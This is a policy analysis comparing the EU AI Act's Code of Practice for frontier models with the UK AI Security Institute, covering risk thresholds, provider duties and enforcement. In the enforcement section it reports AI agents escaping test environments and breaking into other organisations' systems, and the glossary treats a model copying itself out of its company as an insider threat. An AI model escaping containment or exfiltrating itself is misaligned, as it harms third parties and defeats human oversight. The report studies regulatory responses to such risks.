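# Harmonising frontier AI safety standards for the EU AI Act Code of Practice and the UK AI Security Institute

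## The two bodies and what harmonising them would mean

The European Union and the United Kingdom each have a public body that examines the most advanced artificial intelligence models for severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyber attack. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the companies that provide these models under the 2024 AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that researches and tests advanced models but has no regulatory power. The two bodies examine many of the same models, and both must decide what counts as a severe risk and how much dangerous ability in a model is too much. Harmonising their standards would mean aligning those decisions, though people use "harmonising" in several different senses.

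### Models, providers and systemic risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act. The Act's definitions, published in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Significant generality is hard to measure, so the Commission added a working test in guidance of July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train the model.

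A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Several providers have written safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

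The Act does not define "frontier model". People in the field use the term for the most capable current general-purpose models. The nearest legal term is "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing, because another developer has released a better one.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), builds on that phrase. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes harms that an ordinary model could cause equally well. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products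 that other firms build on the model. The definition sets no numerical threshold. A British body could borrow the list of harms, but it would have little use for a test about the Union market.

Lawmakers set a numerical threshold using training compute as a proxy for capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. A provider can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel,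 and it can change the threshold.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the EU Code of Practice text hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, opens with a statement in which the independent experts who chaired the drafting express doubts about the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. They had drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Training compute would be the easiest definition for two authorities to share, since both could use the same figure for each training run. It is also the least informative, because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do.

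### What the AI Office can do and AISI cannot

Providers of models with systemic risk have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out its powers. Article 3 treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are the same in law.

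The Commission's powers work roughly in sequence. It can first request documents and information from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of member state representatives. The Commission can request access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or request its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

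The Commission can back all of this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has to find intent or negligence, but it can fine a provider for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information, as well as for breaches that concern safety directly. The provider has a right to a hearing, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wherever it is headquartered.

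The day-to-day work is likely to be milder than this. The Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that technical talks with providers remain its "first tool of choice", and that it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

AISI has none of these powers. The Code's chairs remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce", while presenting it as a model for recruiting technical staff. AISI cannot compel a provider to hand over a model, and if a test goes badly, it can report the result but cannot hold back the release. This difference affects everything the two bodies might share, such as a definition of dangerous capability. AISI would use the definition to decide what to test and how to describe the findings, and could revise it when the science changes. The AI Office might use it to decide whether a company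 has broken the law, and the Commission would have to defend it in court. The AI Office is therefore likely to be more cautious than AISI about adopting anything experimental.

### Four things "harmonising" can mean

Two bodies can bring their standards together in at least four respects:

1. Categories. Both list the same kinds of risk.
2. Thresholds. Both draw the line at the same level of dangerous ability.
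3. Evidence. Both accept the same tests, run in the same way, as showing where a model stands.
4. Recognition. One body accepts the other's finding in place of its own.

The AI Office and AISI both list cyber offence as a risk category, but they could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold. Suppose a provider is about to release a model called Kestrel (the model, thresholds and figures are invented). The AI Office's threshold is the ability to carry out an attack on a defended company network from start to finish. AISI's is an extra €1 billion a year in expected harm, calculated as the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. Kestrel can complete the attack, so it exceeds the AI Office's threshold. But if criminals would use it for 2,000 additional attempts a year, of which 5% succeed and cause €2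 million of harm each, the added expected harm is €200 million, a fifth of AISI's threshold.

Real thresholds already diverge in this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the main companies' published frameworks and found that the same cyber capability can meet OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model can do, without yet meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns added harm.

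Suppose next that the two bodies agree on a single threshold of three successes in ten attempts on a practice network. AISI's testers switch off the provider's safeguards and spend weeks on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and Kestrel succeeds four times. The AI Office's experts test the version that customers will get, with safeguards on, and it succeeds once. Neither team has made a mistake, but they have measured different things, and the shared threshold doesn't specify whether it applies to the model's full ability or to the version customers will get.

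A common test procedure would not settle whether the AI Office could recognise AISI's findings. Article 92 provides for evaluations by the AI Office and by independent experts whom the Commission appoints, but not for the use of findings from another country's institute. The AI Office could still take an AISI report seriously, but a fine based on AISI's four successes out of ten would invite the objection that the Commission had not evaluated Kestrel.

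These four do not have to be achieved in order. The AI Office could accept AISI's test report as sound evidence and still apply a stricter threshold to it. But Kestrel's second round of tests suggests that shared thresholds are of little use without shared evidence. This is presumably why Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with every company free to set itself stricter limits. They had companies in mind and say little about authorities, but their definition covers both respects in which Kestrel's provider would otherwise face contradictory verdicts, and it does not require anyone to relax a limit.

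### "Harmonised standard" in EU law

EU law uses the word "harmonised" much more narrowly. A harmonised standard is a technical document that one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission reviews the finished text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Article 40 of the Act sets this rule, and Article 55(2) applies it to models with systemic risk.

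Risk definitions written jointly by the AI Office and AISI would therefore not be a harmonised standard, and following them would not shift the burden of proof. To become one, they would have to pass through the standards bodies, which are working on a request from the Commission. The request's ten areas all concern high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants, and none concerns the risks of frontier models.

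Until a harmonised standard covers the duties of general-purpose AI providers, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, takes its place. Providers may choose to sign its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on), which sets out ten commitments on severe risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with their general duties until a harmonised standard appears. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55(2) applies the same rules to the duties on systemic risk.

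Signing the Code has advantages. The AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not bring the presumption of conformity, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an otherwise careful account of the Code that it does. The Commission's FAQ on standards calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the Commission's guidelines explicitly rule it out for the Code. A signatory could therefore follow the Code closely and still, at least in principle, be in breach of the Act, and the AI Office would have no presumption to overcome. Even so, any shared definitions would have to fit the Code, because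 most of the relevant providers have signed it.

### The Seoul commitments

The demand for common definitions is older than the Code. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and the UK, leading AI companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company had to work out for itself where those thresholds should lie.

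Anterola and colleagues judge that the companies did so ad hoc and with limited justification. The frameworks resemble one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and some mechanism of accountability in all twelve. Yet the thresholds differ in scope, precision and even the risks they address, and companies often measure them with internal tests that no outsider can repeat. Anterola and colleagues argue that a company with a weak or unverifiable threshold can release its model sooner while claiming to have kept the same promise as its competitors, who then come under pressure to follow. They base this argument on incentives and do not document a case. The companies, however, seem to accept the premise. Google DeepMind warns in its own framework that its measures protect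 society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

A year later, the Code's drafters also left the choice to the companies. A signatory must define its own systemic risk tiers (measurable levels of risk, which the Code ties to model capabilities) and justify them. CSET points to one improvement, which is that the provider must set its tiers in advance and so cannot quietly loosen them when a release date approaches. But a tier set in advance can still be too lax. A company that sets a lax tier and keeps to it may stand better with the AI Office than one that sets a strict tier and misses it, unless the Office rejects the lax company's justification. The Code gives the Office no common threshold for judging that justification.

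## What the Code of Practice requires of providers

Besides the Safety and Security chapter, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a Transparency chapter and a Copyright chapter with one commitment each, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Both apply to providers of general-purpose models of every size and have little to do with severe risks. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as its licence, training data, computing power and energy use, and keeps the form for at least ten years. If the AI Office or a firm building on the model requests the information, the provider generally has 14 days to supply it, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider adopts a copyright policy, gathers only web data it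 can access lawfully, respects machine-readable refusals such as those in a robots.txt file, limits infringing outputs and names a contact for complaints, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer. The version hosted by the Future of Life Institute lists the chapter's ten commitments roughly in the order a provider meets them with a new model.

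### The framework

A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1). The framework must set out the company's systemic risk tiers, the reasons for them and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. Finally, it must state whether and how outsiders, including governments, have a say in the decision to release a model. Advice from AISI would presumably belong in this last part, but the results of independent evaluations do not.

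The company's management must approve the framework no later than four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first. Suppose the provider of Kestrel, the invented model from the earlier example, notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans a release on 5 April. The four weeks end on 29 March, but management must approve the framework by 22 March, two weeks before the release. The provider then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, which leaves the Office about a week with it before the release.

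The provider must review the framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner after a serious incident or other reason for doubt. The review covers whether the framework is adequate for the models the provider expects to have over the next 12 months. It also covers the provider's own conduct, including every departure from the framework and the reason for it. The provider can change its tiers, but it must record the change and the reasons in a changelog that goes to the AI Office.

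During development, the provider runs light, often automated, tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

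Every signatory must assess the four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks within the five broad areas that the Act names, from public health to society as a whole (Commitment 2). An appendix gives examples, including major accidents, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

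The Code's fixed list of four risks widened what companies have to examine. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, found in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's framework fully covered all four when the Code came out. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

The analysis (Commitment 3) has five parts. The provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert opinion. It tests the model to the standards in a separate appendix. It traces how the model's abilities could lead to harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

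The Code requires providers to estimate risk but leaves the form of the estimate largely to them. A provider may give a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities beside a range of damage in euros. One signatory could therefore describe Kestrel's cyber risk as "moderate", while another described the same risk as a 5–10% chance of €100 million to €500 million in damage. The AI Office could not tell which company thought the model more dangerous. Papadatos still regards compulsory estimates as a major advance, because companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

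Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release. A provider can go without them only if a real search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitably qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. After release, it must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the access rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

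### Measure 4.1 and the decision to proceed

After the analysis, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). Measure 4.1 governs how it does so. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define tiers that meet three conditions:

1. They rest on the model's capabilities. The provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.
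2. They are measurable.
3. They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

For a risk outside the list of four, the provider may use other criteria if tiers do not suit it.

The third condition ensures that a provider has defined at least one tier its model has not yet reached. If Kestrel had already passed the top tier, its provider would have no stated point at which further progress required anything new.

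The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. Reaching a tier does not in itself prevent a release, because a provider can promise certain safeguards at that tier and treat the model as acceptable once they are in place. The Code does not define "acceptable".

Suppose two companies own identical copies of Kestrel, which completes an attack on a practice network in four out of ten attempts. Company A has set its cyber tiers at three and eight successes in ten, and Company B has set a single tier at nine. Both companies satisfy all three conditions, but A must add the safeguards it promised for its lower tier, which Kestrel has reached. B can release Kestrel without them because Kestrel has not reached B's tier.

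B still needs a convincing justification, because the Code requires "appropriate" tiers. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or limiting systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. It defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. The AI Office could therefore reject B's tier and cite other providers' tiers as evidence against it, but if most of those were as lax as B's, they would support B.

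A provider must also leave a safety margin that allows for abilities the model may gain later, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users may get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. If company A chose a margin of one success in ten, it would treat its lower tier as reached at two successes instead of three.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue with development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must do what is necessary to make them acceptable and then repeat the assessment. This can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. The Code standardises nearly every step of this process but leaves open the threshold for acceptable risk.

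There are good reasons for the Code to leave thresholds open. Papadatos accepts that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but he thinks they are still hard to define for every risk because AI risk management is so young. The Code's recitals describe the best methods as an evolving challenge and call for recognition of providers that achieve equal or better safety by other means. A numerical threshold in the Code would also be slow to change. The chairs of the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, but a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones can become useless much sooner.

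The design also suited what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. What companies wrote may differ from what they did, and the final text differs from the draft. But the finding helps to explain why so many providers could sign, and it suggests that the Code adopted an existing practice in which each company sets its own limits.

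Critics object that providers end up assessing themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that the Office is "enforcing against definitions it has little power over" and cannot easily compare. She argues that providers use their own judgement to decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must give the AI Office a detailed justification for each release and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. Her point about comparison is stronger. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling providers how to make them. This would show how one company's tier differs from another's, but would not make the tiers equivalent.

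Papadatos wants future rules to go further and cites aviation as an example of a common limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. But aviation regulators can base their limit on decades of accident records, and nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with AI.

Judging every company by its own tiers is also a lot of work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026. The chairs had recommended 100. A small team could check models against a common threshold more easily than it could assess each provider's argument for its own threshold.

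Because the field is young, it makes sense to keep numbers out of a text that is slow to amend. There is less reason to have no common numbers at all, since the AI Office could put them in guidance, and signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with any guidance it issues. The Office has already begun to limit signatories' freedom. Some companies' frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if the same danger already exists elsewhere, for example because a competitor has released a similar model without them. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that in July 2026 the Office told signatories that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

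### Safeguards and security

If the risks are not yet acceptable, the provider adds safeguards. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) must suit the way the provider releases the model and withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples, none of which are compulsory, include filtering the training data, monitoring users' inputs and the model's outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, beginning with vetted customers.

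Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model from theft. Each provider sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these must include outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, which the glossary defines to include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. An appendix lists the required protections, including encryption, background checks, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, and access reviews at least every six months. A provider may replace any of them with another measure that achieves the same objective.

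The Code sets a common minimum, measured in people, months and euros, for the thieves a provider must keep out, but not for the dangerous abilities of its models. This may be because security specialists had already described attackers in those terms. The Code refers elsewhere to a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. Whatever the reason, the drafters were willing to include a common minimum when they had a workable one.

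The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. It also ends once the provider publishes the model's parameters, because they no longer need protection from theft.

### The Model Report

For each model, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7), though one report may cover closely linked models. The report describes the model and how the provider intends it to behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. It gives detailed reasons for considering the risks acceptable and states when those reasons would no longer hold. It contains the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It also outlines how the provider intends to develop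 the model over the next six months.

The provider must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Kestrel would therefore have to report both results from the earlier example, and the AI Office would see the figure AISI's testers would look for as well as the one for the version customers use.

The provider must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. It does not have to wait for approval, so the AI Office may first read the report on the day customers start using the model. The provider may submit the full version up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must meanwhile supply an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The provider may redact only what national security law requires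 it to.

A provider must update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A serious incident or near miss with a similar model can be enough. If the provider changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or the provider will release a more capable model within a month. Each update must reach the AI Office within five business days of the provider approving it.

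### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

To avoid repeating all of this for every minor model, the Code exempts a model from some duties if it is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the Code's full assessment. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

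The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm. Second, the model's scores on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous ability must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the provider must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

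The comparison is made separately for each risk. Suppose Kestrel's provider produces a smaller version, Kestrel Mini, which scores below Kestrel on general and cyber benchmarks but above it on biology. The provider can skip outside testing for cyber offence but not for biological risk. If a model qualifies for every risk, its provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. The provider still has to write a Model Report and justify its use of the exemption there. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

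The provider makes this judgement itself, as it does with the tiers. It may also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase risk. Several small gains could add up if each model became the reference for the next, and the text does not clearly rule this out.

Unlike the tiers, the exemption would let the AI Office and AISI agree that Kestrel Mini is no more dangerous than Kestrel without agreeing on how dangerous Kestrel is. This would not help with the most capable new models, which by definition have no equally capable model to serve as a reference.

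### Responsibilities, incidents and records

Commitment 8 requires the provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that all of it is adequate. A provider meets this duty if, for example, a board committee oversees risks and an executive with no responsibility for research or products does the monitoring. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that employees can report concerns to the authorities without retaliation.

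Commitment 9 requires a provider to report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model has led, directly or indirectly:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber attack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
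| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report. The provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. It must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

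A weakness of these deadlines is that they start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't apply to incidents the provider fails to notice. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents (AI models acting with some independence) were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

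Under Commitment 10, a provider must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after a model's release and show it to the AI Office on request. It must also publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or limit systemic risk. An outside body such as AISI therefore cannot count on seeing even a summary of every report, let alone the full version that the AI Office receives. Papadatos describes publication as a general requirement, which overstates the duty.

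### Who has signed

The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and committed to showing compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Soares described both companies' positions the same way on 30 July 2026, shortly before enforcement began.

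xAI's partial signature makes no difference to a shared set of risk definitions, because the chapter it accepted is the relevant one. Meta's absence does. The Act binds Meta as it binds every other provider, but Meta has not promised to use systemic risk tiers or to assess the Code's four risks. Definitions that existed only in the Code would reach Meta indirectly at best, as a yardstick against which the AI Office might judge whatever Meta offered in their place.

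### How the Commission interprets the Code

Terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave a lot to interpretation, and the AI Office has started to clarify how to apply them. In February 2026 it set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The third meeting discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability and how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth, on 17 July 2026, covered marginal-risk clauses and the use of real-world data in risk assessment, which could complement pre-release tests.

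The European Commission has also published longer studies. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It considers the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

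Neither document addresses the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. But the study of Commitment 8 shows how the Commission can turn a general duty into a list of specific expectations without amending the Code. A similar study of Measure 4.1 could discuss what an appropriate tier for cyber offence would be. It would not be legally binding, but a company that departed from it would be expected to explain why.

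### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler has direct experience of the Office's dealings with providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

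According to Mondaq, the requests fell into two groups. The first, on safety, asked how providers secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. It asked for those summaries and an account of how the companies complied with copyright law.

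It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says that the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that where the AI Office supervises certain AI systems, as opposed to models, a company need not reply to a simple request but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. If the title means the same for models, the companies were free not to reply. The question has not yet mattered, because Virkkunen said in an interview, covered in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, that they had all replied and that the Office was analysing the answers.

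On 6 November the Commission sent more pointed questions, this time only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, agents built on the two companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to DN, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already reported an inquiry into the incidents. But according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the subjects Virkkunen named at the time were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports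 probably describe those letters.

Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that a formal investigation was possible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that in the autumn the Commission had only asked for information and had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty. According to Mätzler, by December the AI Office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

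The incidents exposed a disagreement about when the Act applies. Some legal experts argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the agents had escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules to testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. No court has ruled on this.

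Signatories have committed to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release, which is more than the narrow reading would require. But the Commission can fine them only for breaches of the Act. If the narrow reading prevailed, the Commission would have little power over a company that failed to report a model's escape from a pre-release test, although such an escape is some of the clearest evidence available about loss of control. The Commission would have even less power over models that a company develops and uses only internally. Papadatos identified these models as a crucial gap when the Code came out, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

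## What the UK AI Security Institute does and on what footing

AISI tests models that companies agree to show it, reports what it finds to those companies and to ministers, and publishes some of the results. It has no regulatory power, so its influence depends on the companies' cooperation and on how seriously people take its tests.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He later recalled that the pace of AI development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

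The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would evaluate models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers thought a public body should do this because companies had no common standard for testing their models and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also needed sensitive national security knowledge that only governments had.

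The same paper said the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The reasons for this caution were scientific as well as political. The government accepted that tests might miss part of what a model can do and might fail to show that its safeguards work, so test results could not justify certifying a system as safe.

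On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

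Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but its stated remit changed. In 2023 the government listed four areas for early tests: dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

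In his letter, Kyle kept loss of control within AISI's remit, even though the word "security" suggests human attackers. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The renaming therefore did little to reduce the overlap with the Code's four specified systemic risks, but it moved AISI further from the AI Act's wider definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights.

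In July 2026 the UK government moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI now describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Before the move, it reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

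### How AISI gets access to models

AISI relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with it before release, according to an admiring opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank. The arrangement was in use by late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. AISI also gets what it calls privileged access to companies' development approaches, which lets it support their safety decisions.

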